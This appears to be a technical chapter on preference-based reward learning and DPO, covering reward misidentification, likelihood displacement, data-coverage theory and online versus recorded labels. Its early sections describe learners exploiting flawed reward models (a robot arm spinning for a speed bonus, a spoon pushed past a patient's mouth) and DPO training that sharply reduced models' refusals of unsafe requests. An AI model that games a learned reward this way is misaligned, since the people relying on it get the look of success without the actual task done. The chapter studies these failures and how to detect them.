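*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) found this pattern in three simulated tasks. In Reacher, an arm has to move its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot feeds a patient with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. The researchers created recordings by adding different amounts of noise to a skilled policy's actions, and a program labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward. They then trained one set of policies on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

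| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate with learned reward | Success rate with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The high accuracy on new comparisons rules out ordinary overfitting. The search for a policy also worked, because the learner found policies that the reward model rated highly. In Reacher, the model gave the failed policies an average score of 45.0 and the successful ones only 3.4.

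The failed Reacher policy folds its arm and spins. In the recordings, faster joint movement happened to coincide with slightly higher rewards, and the reward model learned a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly affects comparisons between recorded clips. If it were 0.01 per unit of speed, a difference of 5 units would add only 0.05 to a clip's score. But a learner that spins 500 units faster than the recordings would gain 5 points, enough to outweigh the penalty for missing the target.

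In the feeding task, the reward model relied on the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where reducing the signed distance also reduces the actual distance. Beyond the mouth, the signed distance becomes negative and keeps falling, so the learner earned a higher score by moving the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

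*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this type of error "reward confusion": the reward model relies on a coincidence in its data. The paper compares the problem to CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always on the right during training. Running right and fetching the coin then earn the same reward, so an agent can learn the wrong goal.

More labels don't necessarily help, because labelling another pair of existing episodes adds no new states. The large dataset's 52,326 pairs are exactly the number that 324 trajectories can form, so it probably contains only 324 different episodes. In the itch task, neither more data nor a larger reward model solved the problem. Performance rose sharply only when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. Mistakes in the labels also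 did more damage than validation accuracy reflected. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models trained on less data with 98.5% accuracy.

These results show that the failure can happen, but not that it is common. Tien and colleagues chose tasks where it occurs, and their reward models were small networks. The previous section gave examples of reward models that extrapolated well enough for the learner to outperform the behavior in its recordings. A developer can't predict from held-out accuracy which of the two outcomes to expect.

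### What DPO leaves free

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between two recorded answers. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 1 nat and lowering the rejected answer's by 1 nat gave a margin of 0.2 and a loss of 0.598.

If training instead lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 1 nat and that of the rejected answer by 3, the margin is 0.1 × (−1 − (−3)) = 0.2, so the loss is again 0.598. But the two policies behave very differently. If the reference gives each of these two answers a probability of 30% and all other answers 40% in total, the probabilities are as follows.

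| Policy | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Preferred up 1 nat, rejected down 1 | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| Preferred down 1 nat, rejected down 3 | 11% | 1% | 87% |

The final policy usually gives an answer that nobody has compared with another, and the loss doesn't depend on whether that answer is good.

A real answer with hundreds of tokens has a tiny probability, so making two such answers less likely frees almost no probability for other answers by itself. The danger comes from generalisation, because the same network produces every answer. Lowering the probability of one refusal, for example, can also lower the probability of thousands of similar refusals.

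Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, argue that this makes DPO riskier than live reinforcement learning with a reward model. They prove that any policy the reward-model route can find also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss has other minimisers too. Their example has three possible answers. The reference gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never gives the third, and the teacher prefers the first to the second. If a policy gives the first answer with probability a and the second with probability b, the loss is

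loss = log(1 + (b / a)^β).

The DPO loss reaches its minimum of zero whenever b = 0 and a is positive. A policy that gives the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time is therefore optimal for DPO. Training with a reward model can't produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives an answer that the reference never gives.

However, the example relies on that zero, whereas language models give every possible answer some probability. In that case, any policy π that DPO can reach is also the best KL-regularised policy for the reward β × log(π / π_ref). This reward fits the recorded comparisons as well as π does, so a reward model could make the same mistake. Chen and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent when DPO searches only the policies that correspond to the permitted reward models. Xu and colleagues' theorem is therefore a weak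 argument against DPO for language models.

In practice, the KL penalty applies to new answers written during training only when the learner is live. Xu and colleagues tested this in a toy problem with eight prompts and eight answers. DPO raised the probability of one answer outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some answers outside the data, but the penalty kept PPO from favouring them.

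Their experiments with language models support the same conclusion. They trained Llama-2-7B on general instructions, then on a public dataset of safety preferences. The model gave safe answers 55.4% of the time after DPO, compared with 99.5% after PPO. When they first trained the model to copy safe answers from the preference dataset, which brought the reference model closer to the recorded answers, DPO's safety rate rose to 71.8%. Some of this gain may come from the extra training on safe answers.

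In a test on competitive programming, each model wrote 1,000 programs per problem and submitted ten. The starting model solved 15.2% of the problems. Training with PPO raised this to 22.4%, but the model trained with DPO solved none and often wrote meaningless code. PPO had a large advantage because it used test results from the model's own new programs during training. Xu and colleagues also tried repeated rounds of DPO on programs that the model had just written, again labelled with test cases, but the resulting model solved only 3.2%. Distribution shift therefore can't be the only reason DPO failed on this task.

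### Falling probability of preferred answers

Researchers have often observed both recorded answers becoming less likely, as in the last row of the table above. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It occurs when the average log-probability of the preferred answers falls during training even as the loss decreases. They consider it benign if the answers that become more likely are about as good as the preferred ones, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

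To find the cause, they trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained the larger Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Because there was only one prompt and the answers were single words, neither answer length nor conflicts between prompts can explain these drops.

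The explanation lies in how a language model chooses a token. The model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, called its hidden state. Each token has its own list of numbers, and the token's score is the inner product of the two lists: multiply the matching entries and add up the results. To widen the margin between "No" and "Never", DPO pushes the hidden state in the direction

vector("No") − vector("Never").

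Suppose these vectors have only two entries, one for agreement and one for mildness. "No" is (−1, 1), "Never" is (−1.2, 0) and "Yes" is (1, 1). The push is "No" minus "Never", which is (0.2, 1). It raises the score of "No" by −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 and the score of "Yes" by 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, so the subtraction cancels most of it and leaves mainly mildness, which "Yes" shares. Training also changes the tokens' own vectors, which helps "No", so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

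Razin and colleagues then showed that this can make a model less safe. They used DPO to train two models solely to refuse unsafe requests. Each model first wrote two answers to each request. The researchers labelled refusals as better than non-refusals, and used a reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After training, the share of requests that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's share fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

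The recorded answers in this experiment came from the same models that the researchers then trained. Distribution shift can therefore develop during training even if the recorded data matches the learner perfectly at the start.

Work from 2026 confirms that displacement is widespread. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to push the probability of both answers towards zero. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls displacement a critical problem for direct methods and cites evidence linking displacement to pairs whose answers are similar by the model's own measures.

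But a falling probability doesn't always mean worse answers. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and found that most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5 nats, but the token that fell most in each answer typically fell by about 10. A 10-nat drop in one token alone makes the whole answer about 22,000 times less likely, though the model may simply choose a different word at that point and continue much as before. Im and colleagues argue that this concentration explains how DPO can improve a model's answers while making the recorded ones less likely.

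Researchers also disagree about what to do with the pairs that cause displacement. Razin and colleagues prevented the fall in refusals by discarding most of these pairs. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) introduces MixDPO, which keeps the difficult pairs but trains on them differently. MixDPO consistently outperformed earlier fixes for displacement in tests with Llama-3-8B and a general preference dataset. This suggests that similar answers can contain useful information that DPO's usual loss handles badly. However, the dataset doesn't directly test refusals, so the result doesn't show that keeping such pairs is safe in every setting.

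### Which checks can detect the problem?

Some warning signs are visible in the recorded data, but the most common tests miss them.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | overfitting to the training pairs | errors on behaviour outside the recording |
| DPO's loss on recorded pairs | whether the learner ranks the recorded answers correctly | how much probability has moved to other answers |
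| Log-probability of each recorded answer before and after training | likelihood displacement | whether the answers that replaced it are better or worse |
| Similarity of the two answers in the model's hidden states | pairs that are likely to cause displacement | whether the displacement will be harmful |
| How the reward model's score responds to each input | reliance on something irrelevant, such as joint speed | mistakes that the developer doesn't recognise as mistakes |
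| Comparison of the learner's new states with the recorded ones | that the learner has left the recording | whether its new behaviour is good |

For DPO, checking the log-probabilities needs the least extra computation, because training already computes them. A developer who monitors only the margin between the two answers misses this information. The findings of Im and colleagues suggest checking individual tokens too, since a single outlier can account for a large fall in log-probability.

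Razin and colleagues developed the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity) to warn of displacement before training starts. It sums the model's hidden states over all the tokens in each answer. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the inner product of the preferred answer's sum with itself. A high score means that the model's hidden states for the two answers are similar. The researchers trained models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores, and on one widely used dataset the groups with higher scores always had more displacement. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Two refusals can have nearly the same hidden states even if they share few words.

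A developer who has the true reward can still be misled by comparing a learned reward with it in the wrong states. Tien and colleagues made this comparison using EPIC, a measure of the difference between two reward functions. Reward models trained on noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those trained on clean labels when compared on the recorded data, but further from it when compared on the states that the learner visited during training.

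Checking how the score responds to each input is more informative, and revealed the bonus for speed in Reacher. This works if someone knows which inputs should matter. That may be feasible for the 23 numbers that describe the Pusher task, but it is much harder for a language model, whose hidden states have thousands of entries with no obvious meaning.

A developer can also run the finished learner and compare its behaviour with the recording, which takes no new labels. In Reacher, the failed policies visited states far from the recorded ones and received far higher scores than successful policies. But a learner that has improved on its data would also visit new states and score higher than the recordings, as T-REX did in most games, so somebody has to look at the new behaviour to tell the difference. In Reacher, the failure was not detected using the 1,770 held-out comparisons, but it would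 be clear after watching the arm spin for a few seconds.

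## How much of the learner's behaviour must the recording cover?

The spinning arm failed because its recordings contained almost nothing like its final behaviour. No recording covers everything, so a developer needs to know how much coverage is enough. Theorists have published two answers that appear to conflict, and they can differ by a factor of hundreds even for a task with only ten steps.

### Single steps and whole trajectories

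A *concentrability coefficient* is the largest ratio between how often a target policy does something and how often the recording contains it. The target is a policy that the developer would like the learner to match, usually the best one. The coefficient has two common versions:

- C_step is the largest ratio for any combination of step, state and action.
- C_traj is the largest ratio for any complete trajectory.

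Suppose a robot passes a row of H switches and sets each one to left or right. The state is the number of the switch in front of it. The data-collecting policy flips a fair coin at every switch, while the target sets them all to left. The target is twice as likely as the data-collecting policy to choose left at each switch, so C_step = 2. The data-collecting policy sets the whole row to left with probability (1/2)^H, so C_traj = 2^H, which is 1,024 for ten switches.

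A thousand recordings of ten switches would contain about 500 examples of "left" at each switch, but only about one trajectory with all ten set to left. With 100 switches, there would still be about 500 examples of "left" at each, but C_traj would be about 1.3 × 10^30, so the target's full trajectory would almost certainly not appear.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) point out in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that C_step can never exceed C_traj. The per-step ratio for a state and action is a weighted average of the ratios for all the trajectories that pass through them, so it can't exceed the largest of those ratios.

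If the robot received a reward after every switch, per-step coverage would usually be enough, because the robot could work out the value of "left" at each switch separately and combine the best settings into a row that nobody recorded. Comparing two whole trajectories only gives information about the difference between their total rewards, so it is less clear whether the robot can still do this.

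### Planning for the least favourable reward

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduce an algorithm called FREEHAND, which is based on pessimism. The basic version assumes that the developer knows how the environment responds to each action. It works as follows:

1. Find the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.
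2. Keep every other reward function that explains the choices nearly as well.
3. For each policy, calculate how far its expected reward exceeds the average reward of a reference set of trajectories. Do this under every remaining reward function and note the lowest margin.
4. Return the policy whose lowest margin is highest.

Suppose policy A behaves much like the recordings, and its margin lies between 0.4 and 0.6 under all the remaining reward functions. Policy B does something nobody recorded, and its margin ranges from −1 to 2. If the best-fitting reward function gives B a margin of 0.8, a learner that used only this function would choose B. FREEHAND chooses A because A's lowest margin, 0.4, is higher than B's, −1.

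The third step uses a margin because comparisons only provide information about differences, so the lowest possible total reward would be meaningless.

FREEHAND only needs the recording to cover the target policy. A learner that simply maximises the best-fitting reward could end up with any policy, so a guarantee for it generally requires the recording to cover all of them. FREEHAND may not find the best policy overall, but with enough comparisons it can match the best policy that the recording covers. If the reference set comes from the recording, then with high probability FREEHAND also does at least as well as the recorded trajectories do on average.

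The fourth step is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues therefore suggest an approximation that alternates between improving the policy and making the reward less favourable to it. They also extend the method to unknown environments, where the learner estimates the environment's response from recorded transitions. Per-step coverage is enough for that estimate.

### What determines the number of comparisons?

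With N comparisons, and leaving out constants, FREEHAND's loss relative to the target is at most

C_r × κ × √(L / N).

L is the logarithm of the effective number of reward functions under consideration. C_r measures coverage. Each reward function has an error in predicting how much better the target is than the reference set, and a typical error on the reward differences between recorded pairs. C_r is the largest ratio of the first error to the second across these functions. It is large if a reward function can fit the recording well and still be badly wrong about the target.

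If the reward can be any function of the whole trajectory, C_r can be as large as √C_traj. It can be much smaller if the reward has a simpler form.

The factor κ measures how hard it is to infer reward differences from the teacher's choices. It is 1 divided by the lowest slope of the function that converts reward differences into choice probabilities. For the logistic function, κ is about 5 if total rewards differ by at most 1, but about 22,000 if they can differ by 10. The learner would need a very large number of labels to distinguish a difference of 10 from a difference of 9, because the teacher picks the worse trajectory only about once in 22,000 comparisons in the first case and about once in 8,100 in the second.

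### A dataset that more labels can't fix

Zhan and colleagues also prove that per-step coverage is not enough in general. Their counterexample has two switches. Half the recorded trajectories are "left, right" and the other half are "right, left". In one possible world, each switch gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right, and in another the rewards are reversed.

| Trajectory | Share of the recording | Total reward if left pays | Total reward if right pays |
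|---|---|---|---|
| left, right | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| right, left | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| left, left | 0% | 2 | 0 |
| right, right | 0% | 0 | 2 |

Both recorded trajectories earn 1 in both worlds, so each is equally likely to be preferred in every comparison, and no number of labels can show which world is real. Whatever the learner does, its losses in the two worlds add up to 2, so it loses at least 1 in one of them. Yet C_step is only 2, because each setting appears in half the recordings at each switch. C_traj is infinite because the best trajectory never appears in the recordings.

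Rewards after every switch would solve the problem immediately, because the developer could see whether "left" had been rewarded. Zhan and colleagues conclude that labels for whole trajectories are fundamentally harder to learn from than labels for single steps.

A second theorem shows that the number of comparisons may have to grow in proportion to C_traj, even when C_traj is finite. Suppose the reward depends on the whole row of ten switches, and only the all-left row earns extra. If coin flips set the switches, about one trajectory in 1,024 is all left, so only about one pair in 500 includes the all-left row. The other pairs contain no information about whether that row is good.

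Comparing single actions avoids this difficulty. Zhan and colleagues analyse a teacher who compares two actions in the same state, according to how much reward each would earn if the best policy then took over. Coverage in this setting is at most the product of three numbers:

- the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state and how often the recording contains it;
- the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes an action and how often it appears as the first action in a comparison;
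- a number that equals 1 if the second action is drawn evenly from all the possibilities, and is higher otherwise.

For the row of switches with fair coin flips, the product is 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, no matter how many switches there are. The factor κ can also be far smaller, because it depends on differences between single actions instead of whole trajectories. But the teacher has to judge each action by what ideal play would achieve afterwards, which is hard for a person to do.

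### Why per-step coverage can be enough

Jia and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion. They prove that per-step coverage is enough to learn from whole-trajectory labels if the total reward is a sum of per-step rewards and the data-collecting policy is *Markov*, meaning that its actions depend only on the current state.

Suppose a fitted reward function has the right total for nearly every recorded trajectory but is wrong at individual steps. The errors must cancel, for example with +1 at the first switch and −1 at the second. Now suppose two common routes lead to the second switch, one with an error of +1 and the other with an error of −1. A Markov policy chooses actions from the current state alone, so it continues in the same way after both routes. No continuation can cancel both errors, so some recorded totals would be wrong and the poor fit would be visible in the data.

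All common routes to a frequently visited state must therefore have nearly the same error, and so must all common continuations from it. The learner can join a route from one recording to a continuation from another without producing a large new error, as long as it avoids rarely visited states. Per-step coverage limits how often it reaches those states.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, strengthen this result. The simplest version by Jia and colleagues requires coverage of every policy the learner might choose, whereas their preference theorem requires it only for the best policy. Their algorithm, OPAC, repeats two steps:

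1. Choose a reward function and a Q-function that make the current policy look as bad as possible compared with the recorded actions. Penalise them if they disagree with each other or fail to explain the teacher's choices.
2. Raise the probability of actions with a high Q, then return to the first step.

After K rounds, the learner picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. With n comparisons, and leaving out logarithmic factors, its expected loss relative to the best policy is of the order of

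H² × √(C_step / n),

multiplied by constants that depend on how the teacher's choices relate to rewards. This assumes enough rounds of training and functions that can represent the true rewards and values.

### Are the two results compatible?

The two-switch dataset has a C_step of 2, yet no learner can succeed with it. This doesn't contradict Ren and Xie's result, which assumes that both trajectories in each pair come independently from a single Markov policy. In the two-switch dataset, the second setting is always the opposite of the first. A Markov policy couldn't produce this pattern, because the state at the second switch doesn't include what happened at the first.

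A Markov policy that chooses left half the time at each switch would produce all four trajectories equally often. One pair in eight would contain "left, left" and "right, right". Their totals differ by 2, so the teacher would choose the better one 88% of the time. The learner could work out which setting is rewarded from a modest number of comparisons.

Adding the first setting to the state wouldn't create a contradiction either. The data-collecting policy would then be Markov, but the target would reach the state "second switch, after left" and choose left there, which never happens in the recording. C_step would therefore be infinite, and Ren and Xie's guarantee would no longer apply.

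Other differences between the papers don't explain the conflict. Zhan and colleagues allow rewards that depend on the whole trajectory, but their two-switch example uses a sum of per-step rewards. In both papers, the trajectories in each pair are independent. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of assumptions, and neither paper proves it.

The coefficient C_r supports this. If the reward is a sum with one unknown weight per switch, and independent coin flips set the H switches, C_r is at most √(H / 2). That bound is about 2.2 for ten switches and 7.1 for 100, even though C_traj is extremely large for the longer row. For the dataset with opposite settings, C_r is infinite.

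The Markov assumption can easily fail in practice. If one person always sets the switches to "left, right" and another always sets them to "right, left", each follows a Markov policy, but pooling their recordings produces exactly the dataset on which every learner fails. Many real datasets combine several people or policies, and people also remember things that the recorded state leaves out.

### How many trajectories does the guarantee require?

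Setting the loss to a chosen value and solving for n gives

n = H⁴ × C_step / loss².

For H = 10, C_step = 2 and an allowed loss of 1 out of a maximum total reward of 10, n is 10,000 × 2 / 1 = 20,000. Halving the allowed loss raises n to 80,000. For a Pusher-length task with H = 100 and an allowed loss of 10 out of 100, n is 2 million. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they show how the requirement grows but are not recommended dataset sizes.

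These results apply most directly when each trajectory has a numerical score. Ren and Xie prove that, with such scores, the number of trajectories any algorithm needs grows at least as fast as H⁴, even with only two actions, predictable dynamics and good coverage. When there is a reward after every step, the corresponding lower bound grows as H³. Having only one score per trajectory can therefore require H times as many trajectories, or ten times as many when H = 10.

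For comparisons, n is the number of pairs, so 20,000 comparisons involve 40,000 trajectories. The constants for the teacher's choices increase the number needed further, and they may be large. Jia and colleagues have a similar bound that grows exponentially with the range of total rewards, and they consider this growth a fundamental property of the Bradley–Terry model. In the bound for FREEHAND, the number of comparisons grows with κ², which is about 490 million if total rewards differ by up to 10 and enter the logistic function unscaled. If the teacher's choices depend on a tenth of the reward difference instead, κ² falls to about 2,600.

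These bounds assume the least informative comparisons possible, and typical pairs may have much more similar totals. But the bounds still suggest that a dataset shouldn't consist mainly of pairs in which one trajectory is obviously better. The teacher's choice in such a pair is easy to predict and gives little information about how much better that trajectory is.

### Tasks that succeed only if every step succeeds

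The per-step coverage guarantees by Jia and colleagues and by Ren and Xie require the total reward to be a sum of per-step rewards. Some tasks don't have this structure. For example, one invalid step makes a whole proof invalid, and an assembled device may not work if one part is missing.

Ren and Xie show that such tasks can require on the order of 2^H trajectories, even when C_step is at most 2 and the physics is predictable. In the switches example, suppose each switch has a secret correct position and the robot succeeds only if all of them are right. Ten switches set at random will all be right once in 1,024 attempts on average, and a failed attempt doesn't show which switches were wrong.

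Their theorem says that with n labelled trajectories, the learner's expected shortfall in success probability can be at least

¼ × (1 − n × 2^(1−H)).

To guarantee a shortfall below 1/8, the learner needs more than 2^(H−2) trajectories, where H is the number of steps. The bound is 256 for ten steps, about 262,000 for twenty and about 3 × 10^29 for 100.

The theorem concerns success labels, but replacing them with comparisons wouldn't help if the teacher judges only by success. The developer could simulate each comparison from the two success labels, so it can't contain more information than they do. Comparisons could help a lot if the teacher gives partial credit. If the teacher prefers a row with nine correct switches to one with six, the comparison again provides information about individual switches, even when both attempts fail.

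### Why text is harder to cover

A language model's state includes all the text so far, so its policy is automatically Markov. But by the last token, the state and action together make up the entire answer, so C_step is as large as C_traj and per-step coverage loses its advantage. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their improvement essentially disappears in this setting.

Small differences in token probabilities compound quickly. If the target makes every token in a 500-token answer 2% more likely than the data-collecting model does, it makes the complete answer 1.02^500, or about 20,000, times as likely.

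The KL penalty limits this ratio for the best KL-regularised policy, which is the one the learner is supposed to find. The derivation of DPO showed that this policy multiplies an answer's reference probability by exp(r / β) / Z. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most exp(1 / β), however long the answer is. This bound is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and 7.4 for β = 0.5. A recording made with the reference policy therefore always covers the best policy to some extent, but it may not cover other policies that training could produce.

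In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO needs *global coverage* to be sure of reaching the best policy, meaning that the recording must cover every answer that any policy might give. They also show that reinforcement learning with a reward model needs only *partial coverage*, of policies that stay within a limited KL divergence of the reference. Both methods use the same recorded comparisons, but only reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to the learner's new answers.

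Suppose the reference model gives some group of strange answers once in a million attempts, and none of them appear in the recording. DPO's loss doesn't directly limit how often the learner gives these answers, but keeping the learner's KL divergence from the reference model to at most 3 nats would limit them to about 26% of its attempts.

The separation is absolute only for answers that the reference never gives, as in the three-answer example by Xu and colleagues. For language models, it is a matter of degree. With the strange answers, the penalty reduces the largest possible ratio only from 1 million to about 260,000, which still leaves a lot of probability on answers that nobody has judged.

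### Adding unlabelled answers to DPO

Song and colleagues use this result to design a hybrid method called HyPO. It adds a KL penalty to DPO, calculated on the learner's new answers:

loss = DPO loss on the recorded pairs + λ × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The learner writes answers during training, and the algorithm compares their probabilities under the current policy and the reference. These answers don't need human labels or scores from a reward model. The weight λ sets the strength of the resulting penalty.

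Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 49.5% each and all others 1% in total. The learner could raise the preferred answer to 87.2% and lower the rejected one to 11.8%. Or it could lower them to 6.7% and 0.9%, leaving 92.4% for the other answers. Both policies have the same DPO loss, but the KL divergence is 0.32 nats for the first and 4.0 nats for the second, so HyPO strongly favours the first.

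Song and colleagues found that HyPO performed better than DPO in experiments on summarisation and general chat. But HyPO keeps only part of DPO's saving in computing time, because the learner has to generate answers throughout training.

The penalty is also limited because it discourages answers that the reference rarely gives, regardless of their quality. In the previous section's example, the reference gave each recorded answer a probability of 30% and all other answers a combined 40%. The policy that favoured the preferred answer has a KL divergence of 0.58 nats, while the policy that moved 87% of its probability to the other answers has a divergence of 0.53 nats. HyPO would therefore slightly favour the second policy, even if those other answers were poor.

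### What can a developer check?

A developer cannot directly measure how well the recording covers the best policy, because nobody knows the best policy before training. The developer can, however, measure how well it covers a particular candidate, such as the trained learner. For a task with few states and actions, counting is enough. In Pusher, each state is described by 23 continuous numbers and exact states never repeat, so the developer has to group similar states together or estimate how densely the recording fills each region.

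If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the developer can use the features of the recorded pairs, without any labels, to calculate an upper limit on C_r for a candidate policy. The calculation shows whether the pairs vary in the direction in which the candidate differs from the reference set. In the dataset with opposite switch settings, the number of switches set to left is always one. A candidate that sets both to left differs in this number, which never varies in the recording.

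The Markov assumption is partly testable too. If earlier actions help predict the next action even when the current state is known, the data-collecting policy wasn't Markov with respect to that state. In the two-switch dataset, the first setting predicts the second perfectly. Logs that identify who or what produced each recording make such patterns easier to find. Finding no pattern is weaker evidence, since the test may have missed a more complicated one.

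Repeated labels can test the Bradley–Terry model. If A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%, the model implies that each reward difference is about 1, so A should beat C in about 88%. A result far from 88% would mean that the model doesn't fit this teacher. But a result close to 88% wouldn't show whether the total reward is a sum of per-step rewards, or whether the learner's reward functions include the true one. Developers usually have to assume that both are true.

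For language models, a developer with access to the data-collecting model can sample new answers from the learner and calculate the ratio of each answer's probability under the learner to its probability under that model. The average logarithm of these ratios estimates the KL divergence, but the theorems for whole answers depend on the largest ratio, which a sample can easily miss. An answer that the learner gives once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 samples.

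## How much do fresh comparisons add?

If the recording covers the learner's current behaviour poorly, a developer can pay for more labels on that behaviour. In the 2017 robot and game experiments, a version trained only on early labels did badly, but its recordings were unusually narrow. The evidence from language models is more mixed.

### The same number of labels, early or throughout training

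In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran one of the few comparisons in which the versions with and without fresh comparisons used the same number of human labels. They trained the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to summarise texts and to continue stories in a given style. Labellers saw four answers to each prompt and picked the best. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, then used it to train the policy with PPO and a KL penalty.

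In the recorded version, the original model wrote all the answers before training began. In the live version, labellers kept judging the current policy's answers, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times. Labelling was fastest at the start, with three quarters of the live labels due by the halfway point. The table gives the share of prompts on which labellers preferred the live version.

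| Task | Labels used by each version | Live version preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |
| Happy story continuations | 5,000 | 50% |
| Vividly descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit summaries, but the table of results, based on 1,024 posts with three labellers each, gives 64%.

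Even the lower figure is uncertain, because each version was trained only once. On the same Reddit task, a live version with 30,000 labels beat one with 60,000 on 60% of posts. Extra labels shouldn't make a summariser worse, so chance differences between training runs can apparently be almost as large as the gap between live and recorded labels. Live labels probably still helped, though by an unknown amount, because the live version did better on both summarising tasks and the recorded version often wrote inaccurate summaries.

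For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues suggest that recorded labels were enough because the tasks need little data. Policies trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels performed about equally well. A language model can already distinguish cheerful text from gloomy text, so the labels mainly have to show which one the teacher wants.

Live labelling also had a drawback that the preference scores don't reflect. The live summariser mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which made up 71% of its sentences for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Labellers nevertheless preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues think that many labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The researchers noticed this too late, partly because quality control is harder when labels go straight into training. By the time they identified a careless labeller,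 the reward model might already have learned from that person's answers.

They therefore recommended working in batches. The developer collects labels on the current policy's answers, trains the policy with the reward model held fixed, and then collects another batch. This leaves time to check the labels. Much of the later work on *on-policy* preference learning, in which the current policy generates the answers, also uses batches.

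### Live labels from another model

People are slow to label new answers, but another model can do it within the training loop. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, had the current learner write two answers at each training step. A second language model chose between them, and the learner trained on the pair with DPO or a similar method. In human evaluations on several tasks, this method outperformed training on a fixed dataset.

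In the same year, Tang, Guo and colleagues tested possible reasons for this advantage in *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*. They found that neither poor coverage nor low-quality recorded answers convincingly explained the gap alone, and that it persisted with different loss functions and larger policies. Compared with policies trained on fresh pairs, those trained on recorded pairs were better at telling which of two answers was preferred but worse at writing answers. As with the reward models that scored well on held-out comparisons, ranking recorded behaviour correctly was a poor guide to what the learner would do.

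These experiments used older models and don't explain why fresh pairs help. A 2026 theory offers a more precise explanation, in which coverage matters but changes during training.

### How one round improves the next

The previous section treated coverage as a fixed property of the recording. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses how coverage changes when the learner writes new answers for every round. If a round brings the learner closer to the target policy, which is the best KL-regularised policy, the learner's next answers are more like the target's, so comparing them is more informative.

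Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, one good and one poor, and the reference model gives the good one 1% of the time. If the good answer's reward is 0.46 higher and β = 0.1, the target policy gives each answer about half the time. A comparison gives information only when the pair contains one of each, and the teacher then prefers the good answer with probability σ(0.46), or about 61%.

Only about 2% of the pairs written by the reference model contain both answers. The next table shows how precisely the learner can then estimate the correct share of good answers, 50%. Each range extends one standard error on either side of 50%.

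| Comparisons used for the estimate | Pairs with both answers | Learner's share of good answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 written by the reference model | 198 | 19% to 81% |
| 20,000 written by the reference model | 396 | 26% to 74% |
| 10,000 written by a learner that gives 19% good answers | about 3,080 | 41% to 59% |

A developer who can collect 20,000 labels does better to use half on the reference model's answers, train, and then use the other half on the new learner's answers. Reaching the same precision with the reference model's answers alone would take about 155,000 labeled pairs.

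Training in rounds needs enough labels per round to get started, because a round that is too small can leave the learner no better off. Of 1,000 pairs from the reference model, only about 20 contain both answers, and a learner trained on them may give the good answer anywhere from 1% to 99% of the time. A learner at 99% produces as few informative pairs as the reference model did.

Kim and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, C. They describe each answer by a list of numerical features. C is the variance of these features under the target policy divided by their variance under the policy that writes the answers, taken in the direction where this ratio is largest. With a single feature that is 1 for the good answer and 0 for the poor one, the variance is 0.25 under the target policy and 0.0099 under the reference policy, so C is about 25 when the reference policy writes the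 answers. When a learner that gives 19% good answers writes them, C is 1.6.

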